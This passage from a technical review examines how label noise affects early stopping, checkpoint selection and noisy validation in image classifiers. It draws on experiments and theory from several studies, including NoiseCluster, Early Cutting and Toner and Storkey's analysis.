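To study this noise systematically, they built the CIFAR20-SDN dataset from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 20 classes of five subclasses each. In every class, they gave a chosen share of the last subclass the label of the next class. For example, the aquatic mammals are beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales, and some or all of the whales are labeled "fish". In the most extreme version, every image in these last subclasses is mislabeled, so 20% of all labels are wrong.

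They trained a network on this version and on three other kinds of noise at the same rate, and recorded the highest clean accuracy at any epoch. In a separate test, after 300 epochs, they froze every layer of the network except the last and retrained that layer from scratch on clean labels:

| Noise in the training labels | Best accuracy at any epoch | Accuracy after retraining the last layer on clean labels |
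|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 85.3% |
| Symmetric, 20% | 72.3% | 73.4% |
| Instance-dependent, 20% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Pairwise, 20% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Subclass-dominant, 20% | 68.5% | 81.7% |

The first column of accuracies already assumes perfect stopping, because it uses the best epoch as measured on clean test labels. Under subclass-dominant noise, accuracy at that epoch is still almost 17 percentage points lower than with clean training, and stopping at a different epoch would not recover any of that loss. Under the other kinds of noise, accuracy at the best epoch is 12 to 13 points lower, so a good stopping rule doesn't restore clean performance there either.

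A rough calculation suggests that the mislabelled subclasses account for nearly all of the 17 points lost. They make up a fifth of the test images. A network that got all of them wrong, and did as well on the rest as the network trained on clean labels, would score 0.8 × 85.2% = 68.1%. The best checkpoint scored 68.5%, so it had probably learned nearly all the wrong rules.

Of the four kinds of noise, subclass-dominant noise gives the worst result at the best checkpoint but the best result after retraining the last layer. Retraining adds 13 points, compared with one for symmetric noise. The earlier layers must therefore still distinguish whales from fish. This makes sense because a network has to recognise whales to label them all as fish, whereas fitting scattered random labels requires learning accidental details of single images. No checkpoint was a good model because the last layer had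 always been trained on the wrong labels, even though the earlier layers had learned most of what a good model needs.

### How much of a subclass has to be wrong

Early stopping can still work on this kind of noise if few enough labels are wrong. When Bai and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels within the affected subclasses from none to all, early stopping worked well in every class at low rates. The number of wrong labels the network learned rose rapidly once more than half of a subclass was mislabelled. This fits the proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, whose guarantee for early stopping requires wrong labels to be a limited minority in every cluster of similar inputs. As long as most whales are labelled correctly, the whale examples together push the network toward the right label.

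The appearance of the images also matters. Whales look so much like fish that a network easily learns to label them as fish. In classes whose members all look similar, such as trees and flowers, a misplaced subclass stands out, and the network learns the wrong label less readily. A misplaced subclass stands out less among insects because they vary more in appearance.

Giving a network better features before it trains on the labels can make it learn the wrong labels faster. Bai and colleagues tested networks that had first learned from the images without labels, a technique called self-supervised pretraining. With 18% of the labels wrong, these networks learned both the correct and the wrong labels faster than a network trained from scratch. After a few epochs, the gap between how well they had learned the correct labels and the wrong ones was smaller than without pretraining. Early stopping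 relies on this gap, so a smaller gap limits how much it can help.

The same pattern appeared in Clothing1M, a dataset of about a million clothing pictures from the internet. Part of it has both recorded and corrected labels. In one group of leather jackets, 313 were mislabeled, mostly as trench coats, and only 23 were labeled correctly. A common way to clean such data is to stop training early and keep only the images whose recorded labels agree with the network's predictions. Here, this procedure discarded the 23 correct examples and kept the mislabeled ones, which raised the group's error rate from over 90% to almost 100%.

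### The earliest mistakes do the most damage

In the experiments on landed aircraft and whales, the researchers planted one known error per class. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead sorted a large mixture of errors by how soon a network learned them. They used instance-dependent noise to mislabel 40% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, then trained a network on the full set. They counted an image as learned once the network had predicted its recorded label for two epochs in a row.

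They ranked the 20,000 mislabelled images by this learning time and divided them into five groups of 4,000. They added each group to the same 30,000 correctly labelled images, so all five datasets had about 12% wrong labels, and trained new networks from scratch on each dataset. Clean accuracy was lowest for networks trained with the mistakes that the original network had learned first, and higher for those trained with mistakes it had learned later. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar.

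An influence score puts numbers on the two ends of this range. It estimates how much a training example raises or lowers the network's loss on clean held-out images, with positive scores for examples that do harm:

| Group of 4,000 training images | Mean influence score |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled, learned first | 4.96 |
| Mislabelled, learned last | 3.01 |
| Correctly labelled, learned first | −2.22 |

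By this estimate, a mislabelled image from the earliest group does about 65% more harm than one from the latest group.

Yuan and colleagues call the harmful early group "mislabelled easy examples". Typical cases are an aircraft photographed against the sea and labelled "ship", and a picture with a mostly orange background labelled "orange". To measure how misleading such images are, the researchers used the features that the network computes just before its final layer. For each mislabelled image, they divided the distance to the centre of the wrong class by the distance to the centre of the true class, so a ratio below one means that the image lies closer to the wrong class. In a run with 20% noise, at epoch 10, the median ratio was 0.83 for the mislabelled easy examples and 3.92 for the other mislabelled images. The ratio was below one for 53.8% of the easy examples and 5.4% of the others.

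A network that had already trained on the 30,000 correctly labelled images also learned the early groups faster than the late ones, so the order of learning was not an accident of one run. Something about the images in the early groups makes their wrong labels easy to fit, even for a network that has already learned the classes well.

This is a problem for early stopping, which helps by cutting off what a network learns late. It removes the less harmful mistakes and keeps the worst ones. Methods that select training examples by their loss have the same problem. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves that, in its two-patch model, the examples with a small loss after the first stage are the correctly labelled ones. The proof assumes that labels flip at random, regardless of the input. But a picture of an aircraft over the sea, wrongly labelled "ship", has a small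 loss early on because its label depends on what the picture looks like.

However, Yuan and colleagues compared networks trained on different datasets and did not measure how the clean error of a single run changed from one checkpoint to the next. Their results show that early learning includes harmful mistakes, but not how good the best stopping point was.

### Using a later checkpoint to find the errors

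If a network learns the corruption early, stopping even earlier loses the signal too. As a remedy, both studies instead train the network for longer and use the later checkpoint to find suspicious labels. They then correct or remove those labels and either continue training or start again.

NoiseCluster, the method of Bai and colleagues, relies on what the network's earlier layers still know about mislabelled subclasses. It works as follows:

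1. Train on the noisy labels well past the usual point for early stopping. For CIFAR20-SDN, this was epoch 80 of 300.
2. Take the features from the layer before the last and compress them to two dimensions.
3. Within each recorded class, group the images that lie close together. Treat the largest group as correctly labelled and the remaining groups as suspect.
4. Compare every suspect group with the nearby images of each class, using the distances between the closest images. Give the whole group the label of the nearest class.
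5. Continue training with the corrected labels.

With this method, whales that carry the label "fish" form a small group of their own inside the fish class. If that group lies closest to the dolphins and seals, NoiseCluster returns it to the aquatic mammals. The method improved accuracy at every noise rate:

| Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels in affected subclasses | Standard training | Best rival method | NoiseCluster |
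|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 60% | 70.4% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
| 16% | 80% | 67.4% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| 18% | 90% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 77.0% |
| 20% | 100% | 65.2% | 67.0% | 72.7% |

Most of the gain comes from removing the suspect groups from their recorded classes. Skipping the relabelling lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points at the lowest noise rate and 1.3 at the highest. Features from epoch 20 gave poor results, but any stopping point between epochs 50 and 100 worked about equally well. At epoch 200, the method was slightly less accurate but still beat the best rival.

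NoiseCluster needs no clean labels, but it is consistent with the argument that no rule can detect bias from the recorded data alone, because it also relies on two assumptions. It assumes that the largest group in each class has the right label, and that a group belongs to the class it most resembles. If someone wanted whales labelled as fish, the dataset would look exactly the same and NoiseCluster would introduce errors. Bai and colleagues also warn that the method can fail when mislabelled and correctly labelled images look alike, because they then form a single group.

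Yuan and colleagues' method, Early Cutting, identifies individual images for which the network's prediction has changed. It builds on *Late Stopping* (2023), which selects training examples by when the network learns them rather than by their loss. A large loss may indicate a wrong label, but correctly labelled images that are hard to recognise also have large losses.

Early Cutting begins with the images that the network learned early, which earlier methods would have trusted. It then takes the network at a later epoch, when overfitting is about to set in, and checks the earliest two thirds of these images again. It removes an image if three things are true of the later network:

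- Its loss on the recorded label is among the highest 10%.
- Its confidence in its own prediction is among the highest 20%.
- Its loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the image.

Together, these conditions select images for which the network earlier predicted the recorded label but later confidently predicts a different class. After three rounds of this procedure, a new network trains on the remaining images.

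To isolate the effect of the extra check, Yuan and colleagues compared selection by learning time with and without it. They used CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, and each method kept 60% of the images:

| Type of noise | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Additional images removed | Share of these with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 89.4% | 89.7% | 98 | 56% |
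| Asymmetric | 84.3% | 84.9% | 191 | 95% |
| Pairwise | 84.7% | 85.9% | 161 | 46% |
| Instance-dependent | 83.1% | 84.3% | 300 | 91% |

Under instance-dependent noise, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, although the check removed only 300 images and the share of wrong labels in the selected set fell only slightly, from 12.5% to 12.1%. This supports the claim that a few early mistakes do a lot of damage. The pairwise result is harder to interpret because most of the removed images had correct labels. The comparison also doesn't report variation between runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

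The full version of Early Cutting reached 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, compared with 82.8% for standard training and 88.3% for Late Stopping. Part of that margin probably comes from its other additions, such as training two networks that learn from each other's predictions. It also uses the noise rate, which a practitioner would have to estimate, to decide how many images to keep. Yuan and colleagues add that the check might remove correctly labelled images of rare classes.

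Early Cutting can only find a mislabelled example if the network later predicts a different label. It could plausibly catch the aircraft over the sea, because the network also trains on many correctly labelled aircraft and can learn to ignore the water. If every landed aircraft is labelled "automobile", nothing in the data contradicts that label. The later network would probably still predict "automobile" with low loss, so the check would miss the mistake. NoiseCluster is better suited to that case, because it looks at where the whole group lies and doesn't need the network's prediction to differ from the label.

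### Random labels that do no lasting harm

If the noise is unpredictable instead, stopping earlier may not help, because fitting the noise need not affect predictions on new examples. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's cats-and-dogs experiment, the large, deep networks would have been worse if training had stopped before they fitted the randomly labelled automobiles.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová compared networks with roughly 1, 10 and 100 adjustable parameters per training image. Early stopping helped the small and shallow networks, as well as those whose features stayed fixed at random values.

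The result for large, deep networks held when the researchers changed the loss function, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of images per training step, and when they added randomly cropped and mirrored images. For one residual network, a widely used deep design, they raised the share of random labels as high as 80%. The network still fitted all of them, and its clean error stayed close to the lowest value it had reached. That lowest value varied considerably across these tests, so the absence of a late rise in error doesn't mean that the noise was harmless.

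In another experiment, the random labels were moved from automobiles to some of the cats and dogs, which rules out the possibility that the network simply treats automobiles as a separate case. The larger deep networks again performed best after fitting all the random labels, although some of those trained with squared error then showed a visible rise in clean error.

A network with enough capacity can fit a random label with a small adjustment around that one photograph. But the labels on the landed aircraft all agree, so a network fits them most easily by learning a rule, which then applies to every landed aircraft it processes later.

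### What decides whether fitting noise is harmful

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a simpler model, a kernel method, for which they could calculate the best stopping point exactly. A kernel method predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training input. Training adjusts the weight given to each training input, while the formula for similarity, called the kernel, stays fixed.

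The inputs are random points on a sphere in a very large number of dimensions, and a linear boundary separates the two true classes. A fraction ε of the training labels is random, regardless of the true class. The number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

In so many dimensions, two random inputs are almost at right angles to each other, and the kernel splits into two parts:

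- **The linear part**, with strength μ₁, measures how far two different inputs point in the same direction. It learns the rule and carries over to new inputs.
- **The self-similarity part**, with strength μ⋆, combines everything else in the kernel. It acts almost entirely on the similarity of an input to itself, so it lets the model fit one training label without directly affecting predictions on new inputs.

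Whether early stopping helps depends on the ratio μ₁/μ⋆ and a critical value that the share of random labels determines:

c(ε) = [π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

This gives three regimes:

| Ratio | Clean error during training | Best stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁/μ⋆ above c(ε) | Falls, then rises as the model fits the random labels | Before the end |
| μ₁/μ⋆ below c(ε) | Falls until the model has fitted every label, but ends higher than with the best kernel | At the end |
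| μ₁/μ⋆ equal to c(ε) | Falls until the model has fitted every label and ends at the lowest value that any kernel of this kind reaches at any time | At the end |

This happens because gradient flow first fits the directions in which the training inputs vary most, where the rule stands out clearly from the random labels. It fits the directions with little variation last, and there the random labels make up more of what remains to be fitted. If the self-similarity part is strong enough, it absorbs most of this remainder and hardly affects predictions on new inputs. If it is too weak, the linear part fits the remainder instead, which adds more noise than signal to those predictions. Early stopping then helps for the same reason as in the two-rate run where the model learned the signal first.

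The critical ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%, so more noise requires a relatively stronger self-similarity part. For a kernel with a ratio of about 0.73, training to the end is best when up to 26% of the labels are random. Above that, early stopping helps, but the gains Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report for this kernel are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

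The boundary does not depend on the number of training examples per dimension or the scale of the starting weights. More examples per dimension change the size of the gain from early stopping, but not whether there is one. The boundary also stays the same when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, provided that the direction of the true rule is unrelated to those differences.

A penalty on large weights raises the threshold that μ₁ must exceed for early stopping to help. With a penalty of strength λ, early stopping helps only if μ₁ is greater than c(ε) × √(μ⋆² + λ), so the penalty works like additional self-similarity. For a kernel above the critical ratio, the best choice of λ reduces the clean error to the lowest value in the whole family, which early stopping without a penalty never quite reaches.

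The kernel model shows that training to the end can be the best choice even when many labels are random. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks come to behave similarly. The result also doesn't extend to systematic corruption. If the wrong labels followed a linear rule of their own, the linear part of the kernel would learn that rule along with the true one and apply it to new inputs. A stronger self-similarity part could not confine this error to the training examples.

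## When does a corrupted validation set still pick the right checkpoint?

In regression, any bias that a model can learn shifts the prediction that scores best, so models that reproduce the bias score better on a biased validation set. Classification is less sensitive to bias because a classifier names a single class, and the best-scoring class at an input changes only if some wrong label becomes more common there than the right one. If annotators label 30% of wolves as dogs, "wolf" is still the best answer for a photograph of a wolf under both the clean and the noisy labels.

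A perfect classifier still ranks first under a good deal of noise. But early stopping usually compares imperfect classifiers, and noise can change their ranking more easily.

### The same noise rate everywhere

Uniform symmetric noise leaves the whole ranking intact. The earlier calculation for ten classes and 36% noise carries over to any number of classes c and any noise rate n. A correct prediction disagrees with the recorded label with probability n, and a wrong one with probability 1 − n/(c − 1). For a checkpoint with clean error R, the noisy error is therefore

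R̃ = (1 − R)n + R(1 − n/(c − 1)) = R(1 − cn/(c − 1)) + n.

With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, the factor in front of R is 5/9. Clean errors of 10% and 20% become noisy errors of 45.6% and 51.1%, a gap of 5.6 points instead of 10.

Memorisation also shows up clearly in this score. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that fit every training label and then misclassify new examples about as often as the annotators did. With ten classes and 40% noise, such a network has an error of 40% against clean labels and 62.2% against noisy ones.

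The formula holds whichever examples a model gets wrong, even if no model is perfect. For two classes it reduces to R̃ = n + (1 − 2n)R, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits to Angluin and Laird (1988). The ranking stays the same as long as n is below (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. At exactly that rate every model has the same noisy error, and above it the ranking reverses.

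The smaller gap has to be paid for with more validation data. Diochnos proves a bound for training on two-class data with random flips, and the same argument covers a choice among N finished checkpoints. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen checkpoint's clean error is within ε of the best one's if the number of validation examples is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2n)²).

For 100 checkpoints, a margin of five percentage points and a probability of 95%, the bound requires about 6,600 examples with clean labels, 18,400 with 20% noise and 166,000 with 40% noise. These figures are conservative because neighbouring checkpoints agree on most validation examples, so the difference between them can be measured with fewer examples.

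### When some inputs are noisier than others

Now suppose the noise is still symmetric at each input x, but its rate n(x) varies. The derivation above applies to each input separately. A mistake at x adds 1 − cn(x)/(c − 1) to the expected noisy error there, whereas it adds 1 to the clean error. The noisy error is therefore the average noise rate plus a weighted count of mistakes, with less weight on mistakes at noisier inputs.

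Toner and Storkey write the same relation with a covariance. Let n̄ be the average noise rate, and let g(x) be the probability that the model's prediction at x matches the clean label. Then

R̃ = R(1 − cn̄/(c − 1)) + n̄ + [c/(c − 1)] × Cov(g(x), n(x)).

The covariance is positive when a model is more accurate where the labels are noisier, and this raises its noisy error. It is negative when the model's mistakes cluster on the noisy inputs. It corresponds to the term −2E[(h − f)b] in regression, since both depend on where a model's errors fall relative to the label errors.

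In regression, a model that reproduces the bias can score better than a perfect one. Here, a perfect model always scores best if every weight is positive, because each mistake adds to the noisy error. But the noisy error can still rank imperfect models in the wrong order.

In an invented task of telling wolves from dogs, one fifth of the photographs show a fence, and annotators flip 40% of the labels on those photographs and none elsewhere. A mistake on a fence photograph then has a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 in the expected validation error, and a mistake on any other photograph has a weight of 1. Model C errs on 5% of all photographs, none of them with a fence. Model D errs on half of the fence photographs, which is 10% of all photographs, and on no others.

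| Model | Clean error | Noisy error from fence photographs | Noisy error from the rest | Total noisy error | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 8% | 0% | 8% | 0 |
| C | 5% | 8% | 5% | 13% | +0.8 points |
| D | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | −6.4 points |

Choosing by noisy error picks D, which makes twice as many mistakes as C. A larger validation set would only make that choice more certain. Even a model that got every fence photograph wrong would be chosen over C, because its noisy error would be 12% despite a clean error of 20%.

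Training can plausibly produce models like D, because the training set has the same kind of flipped labels on the fence photographs and the network may memorise them. Toner and Storkey also doubt that models trained on noisy labels stay uncorrelated with the noise. If a network keeps improving on the other photographs while it gets worse on the fences, each percentage point of error it removes on the others outweighs up to five points that it adds on the fences. Noisy early stopping could then let training run too long.

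### What class-preserving noise guarantees

The correct label has a probability of at least 60% on every fence photograph, so the most probable noisy label is always the correct one. This makes the noise class-preserving, but C and D show that a validation set with class-preserving noise can still rank two models in the wrong order.

Toner and Storkey set out what does follow in five "facts". They assume a validation set large enough to measure the noisy error precisely.

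| Fact | Class-preserving noise of this kind | Condition on the models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniform and symmetric | None | The lowest noisy error identifies the lowest clean error |
| 2 | Any other kind | None | For some data and some set of models, the lowest noisy error identifies the wrong one |
| 3 | Any kind | One of them is the best possible classifier | That classifier has the lowest noisy error |
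| 4 | Symmetric, with a rate that varies | Their accuracy is uncorrelated with the noise rate | The lowest noisy error identifies the lowest clean error |
| 5 | Asymmetric, with the same rates at every input | None | The loss from choosing by noisy error has an upper limit |

Fact 1 is the straight-line relation, and Fact 4 follows from the covariance formula. Even when accuracy and the noise rate are correlated, their covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, so noise can shift the scores only slightly if its rate hardly varies.

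The proof of Fact 2 starts from a dataset in which every example has the same input. A model then simply picks a class, and its clean error is one minus the clean probability of that class. Noise changes the class probabilities. To rank every pair of models correctly, it has to keep the classes in the same order, ties included, whatever their clean probabilities were. Three steps show how restrictive this is:

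1. If all the classes are equally probable, they must remain so. Each class must therefore gain as many labels through mistakes as it loses.
2. If one class is certain, all the others tie at zero. They must still tie after the noise, so the mistakes must spread evenly over the wrong classes.
3. Both conditions can hold together only if every class has the same noise rate, which makes the noise symmetric at that input.

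The noise rate must also be the same at all inputs. Otherwise, because of the covariance term, one can construct two models whose ranking reverses, as it does for C and D. This leaves only uniform symmetric noise below the (c − 1)/c threshold.

Under Fact 2, bad sets of models exist, but training doesn't necessarily produce them. Toner and Storkey found one among decision trees, which classify by a sequence of simple tests. With 42% pairwise noise, the tree depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. Their neural networks did much better on the same data. The theory doesn't determine how common the problem is, so *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) measures test accuracy at the epoch that noisy validation selects.

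Fact 3 is more general but harder to use. The best possible classifier, called Bayes-optimal, predicts the most probable clean class at every input. In the fence example, it would have a noisy error of 8%, lower than that of C or D. Toner and Storkey think ordinary training is unlikely ever to reach such a classifier.

### Mistakes that copy the annotators

Under asymmetric noise, how much a mistake raises the error measured on noisy labels depends on which wrong class the model predicts. Suppose a dataset of wolves, dogs and several other animals has pairwise noise that labels 40% of wolves as dogs. For a wolf, "wolf" disagrees with the recorded label 40% of the time, "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" always. Calling a wolf a dog therefore adds 0.2 to the expected noisy error, while calling it a cat adds 0.6. If the other classes have the same kind of noise, a model whose mistakes match the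 annotators' can make three times as many mistakes as a model whose mistakes don't, and still get the same score.

This difference in cost determines the limit in Fact 5. Let n be the noise rate, and let n_max and n_min be the highest and lowest rates at which labels move to any single wrong class. If the chosen checkpoint has noisy error R̃, its clean error exceeds that of the best stopping point by at most

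(R̃ − n) × [1/(1 − n − n_max) − 1/(1 − n − n_min)].

In one of Toner and Storkey's examples, the pairwise noise rate is 40% and the lowest noisy error in the run is 50%, ten points above a perfect model's 40%. If the chosen checkpoint's mistakes all predict the class that annotators confuse with the true one, its clean error is 0.10/0.2 = 50%. Another checkpoint with practically the same noisy error might make only mistakes that predict some other wrong class, and its clean error would be 0.10/0.6 = 16.7%. Choosing by noisy error could therefore raise clean error by 33.3 percentage points.

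Their other example has three classes, where half of each class's labels are right and 30% and 20% go to the two wrong classes. If the best noisy accuracy is 40%, the possible loss is 16.7 points. The proof assumes that every input has a single correct class and that all classes have the same set of error rates, in any order. Toner and Storkey describe both limits as loose, but the limits tighten as the noisy error approaches n, because a checkpoint close to that floor can make very few mistakes of any kind.

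Chen and colleagues had already proved a guarantee that works close to the floor. It makes three assumptions:

- The noise depends only on the true class, and not on anything else about the input.
- Every class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any single wrong one.
- The candidates include a perfect classifier.

The perfect classifier then has the lowest noisy error, n, and any classifier with a noisy error close to n is also close to perfect. A classifier with noisy error R̃ has a clean error of at most (R̃ − n)/d, where d is the smallest difference, across all classes, between the share of labels that are right and the share that go to any one wrong class. Under 40% pairwise noise, n is 40% and d is 0.2, so a checkpoint with a noisy error of 42% has a clean error of at most 10%. At a noisy error of 50%, the bound rises to 50%.

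Chen and colleagues conclude that a noisy validation set is reliable for early stopping. Their theorem supports this for checkpoints close to the floor. It doesn't establish which of two mediocre checkpoints is better, and a practitioner who doesn't know n can't tell how close the floor is.

They also argue that a small validation set is enough. With 1,000 noisy examples, there is at least a 99% probability that a model's true noisy accuracy is at most 4.8 percentage points below its measured noisy accuracy. That margin applies to a single model fixed in advance. For the highest scorer among 100 checkpoints, a standard correction widens it to 6.8 points. Under 40% pairwise noise, dividing by d turns even the 4.8 points into as much as 24 points of clean error.

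The assumption that noise depends only on the class can fail even when the overall error rates look safe. In Bai and colleagues' experiment with landed aircraft, about 73% of all aircraft kept the right label, so a count by class would not reveal a problem. But the most probable noisy label for a landed aircraft is "automobile", so the noise is not class-preserving. Mistaking a landed aircraft for an automobile therefore has a negative weight, and a network that always does so scores better on the noisy labels than a perfect one.

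### How much signal the noise leaves

*Label Noise* gives a measure for noise of any form, including noise that varies with the input. In this paper, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) define the relative signal strength at an input. It compares how clearly the noisy labels favour one class with how clearly the clean labels do. Let p_j and p̃_j be the clean and noisy probabilities of class j at input x. The relative signal strength is

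M(x) = min over j of (max p̃ − p̃_j) / (max p − p_j),

where max p and max p̃ are the highest clean and noisy class probabilities, and 0/0 counts as infinite. Suppose that the second of three classes is certain to be correct, and that the noisy probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The noisy labels favour the second class by 0.3 over the first and by 0.5 over the third, compared with a lead of 1 in the clean labels, so M is 0.3. If the most probable noisy label is wrong, M is zero.

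With two classes, M is (p̃ − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if that ratio is negative, where p is the clean probability of either class and p̃ is the corrupted probability of the same class. A fence photograph that certainly shows a wolf has M = (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. The weight of a mistake on that photograph is also 0.2, and M always equals this weight when the noise is symmetric and class-preserving.

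Zhu and colleagues use M to limit the clean error of any classifier. Let R* and R̃* be the lowest clean and noisy errors that any classifier could achieve. For every positive number κ,

R − R* ≤ P(M ≤ κ) + (R̃ − R̃*)/κ,

where P(M ≤ κ) is the share of the data whose signal strength is κ or lower. Model D's noisy error is two points above the minimum of 8%. Setting κ just below 0.2 leaves no data in the first term, and the second term comes to 10%, which is exactly D's clean error. For model C, the best choice of κ gives a limit of 25%, although its clean error is 5%. The inequality thus caps the harm from choosing D without revealing that C was better.

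Inputs where M is zero stay in the first term for every κ, so no improvement in the noisy score can make up for them. Zhu and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every method that learns from noisy labels alone. In the worst case, none can do much better than treating the recorded labels as correct and minimising the error on them.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion for two classes. Without clean examples or strong assumptions, the worst-case error stays proportional to the average noise rate, however much noisy data there is. Their upper limit on the share of wrong predictions is cruder. It is three times the highest combined flip rate of the two classes, plus a term that vanishes with more data, so it exceeds 100% once that rate passes one third. Relative signal strength gives a more useful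 answer because it distinguishes noise that changes the most probable label from noise that only makes that label less certain.

### When the best classifier stays the same

Zhu and colleagues call a problem immune to label noise if the most probable class at every input is the same under clean and noisy labels. This is the class-preserving condition. They work out which kinds of noise satisfy it, and this depends on how ambiguous the inputs are.

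If every input has one certain correct class, immunity to label noise holds exactly when the correct label is still more probable than any other single label for every input. The noise may vary between inputs and favour some wrong classes over others. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels could be wrong and the condition could still hold.

Label noise changes the best answer much more easily on ambiguous inputs. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a wolf with probability 55% and a dog with probability 45%, and annotators label 20% of wolves as dogs but never the reverse. The probability of the label "wolf" falls to 0.8 × 55% = 44%, so "dog" becomes the best answer on the noisy labels. On a sharp photograph of a wolf, the same annotators would still write "wolf" 80% of the time. The best answer is guaranteed to stay the same for all clean probabilities only if the noise is symmetric at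 every input, with a rate below (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes.

That rate may vary between inputs, whereas Fact 1 requires a constant one. Immunity preserves the ranking of only the best possible classifier, not of every classifier as Fact 1 does. The fence photographs satisfy the condition for immunity, but D still ranks ahead of C under the noisy labels.

Label noise from real annotators may come close to immunity, even though it isn't symmetric. Zhu and colleagues examined CIFAR-10N, which adds human annotators' labels to the CIFAR-10 photographs. In its noisiest version, 40.21% of the labels are wrong. They trained one simple classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy labels, using image features from a pretrained network, and used the predictions to estimate the class probabilities. They estimated that the signal strength is zero for at most about 4% of the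 data.

Zhu and colleagues offer this figure as a conjecture. A simple classifier may miss a consistent error confined to a small group of images, such as those of landed aircraft. The calculation also requires clean labels, so a practitioner with only noisy labels can't repeat it. Even if the estimate is right, choosing a checkpoint by noisy error could still go wrong on the remaining 96%, because a weak signal reduces the weight of mistakes there too.

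### Images with several correct labels

Scores computed on noisy labels can also make a model look better than it is when annotators leave correct labels out. In *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning*, Liu, Perantoni and colleagues (2025) studied satellite images that each show several types of land cover. Their training data record only one type per image and treat all the others as absent. In one dataset, an image has 2.9 correct labels on average, so about 65% of the correct labels are missing.

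This dataset has two versions. The random version keeps one correct label, chosen at random. The dominant version keeps the label of the prevailing type of land cover, much as an annotator might name only the most conspicuous thing in the scene.

They scored models by mean average precision, for which higher is better. For each class, the model ranks the images by how likely they are to contain it. Average precision combines the share of selected images that are correct (precision) with the share of all correct images found so far (recall), and the mean runs over the classes. If β is the share of a class's correct labels that are missing, the noisy and clean scores are related roughly as follows:

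- **Random version:** noisy score ≈ (1 − β) × clean score. The model can't predict which labels are missing, so it finds many images that count as mistakes on the noisy labels. Across classes, the noisy score is a lower bound on the clean one.
- **Dominant version:** noisy score ≈ clean score/(1 − β). The model learns to name only the prevailing land cover, as the labels do. If the model also performs better on classes with fewer missing labels, the noisy score becomes an upper bound on the clean one.

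Suppose 100 images contain water, but only the 40 in which water dominates are labeled as water. A model that selects exactly those 40 has 100% noisy recall and precision, but it misses the other 60. The recorded answer for water is wrong in all 60, so this noise is not class-preserving.

If the validation score were too high by the same amount throughout training, it would still rank the checkpoints correctly, but here the inflation changes during training. Under dominant noise, Liu and colleagues describe an early phase that resembles the random version, then a transition, and finally a phase in which the network fits the annotators' rule. With β = 0.5, a clean score of 0.40 in the early phase corresponds to a noisy score of about 0.20. If the clean score later dropped to 0.35, the noisy score could still rise to 0.70.

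Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the noisy and clean scores peak at the same time, and they use the noisy peak to decide when to start correcting labels. Their proof covers only the late part of the early phase. They assume that the factor between the two scores is constant and that its covariance with the model's performance on each class has settled. Both assumptions are reasonable when labels are missing at random. Under dominant noise, the factor starts to grow once the network learns which labels the annotators leave out, and the noisy score can keep rising after the clean score has peaked.

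## How much accuracy is lost in practice?

Under pairwise noise, noisy early stopping can in theory reduce accuracy by more than 30 percentage points. Only experiments can show whether real training runs lose nearly that much. Toner and Storkey took image datasets with clean labels, corrupted the training labels, and compared stopping on equally corrupted validation labels with stopping on clean ones.

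### Ten datasets and six loss functions

Their ten noisy datasets came from five collections of small images: MNIST and EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothes), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Four had symmetric noise, four had asymmetric noise, and in the other two the noise also depended on the image. On each dataset they trained networks with cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classification, and with five alternatives that are less sensitive to wrong labels. They ran each of the 60 combinations of dataset and loss function three times. They compared noisy and clean early stopping, both with a patience of ten epochs, against training without early stopping and keeping the model from the last epoch.

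These rows show the range of results, as accuracy on clean test labels:

| Dataset and noise | Loss function | Noisy stopping | Clean stopping | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% of labels redrawn at random | Cross-entropy | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | Cross-entropy | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| MNIST, 30% image-dependent | Cross-entropy | 97.4% | 97.5% | 92.8% |
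| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | Cross-entropy | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | Forward-corrected cross-entropy | 84.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric | Generalised cross-entropy | 58.0% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
| EMNIST, errors copied from a simple classifier | Squared error | 53.9% | 75.1% | 76.3% |

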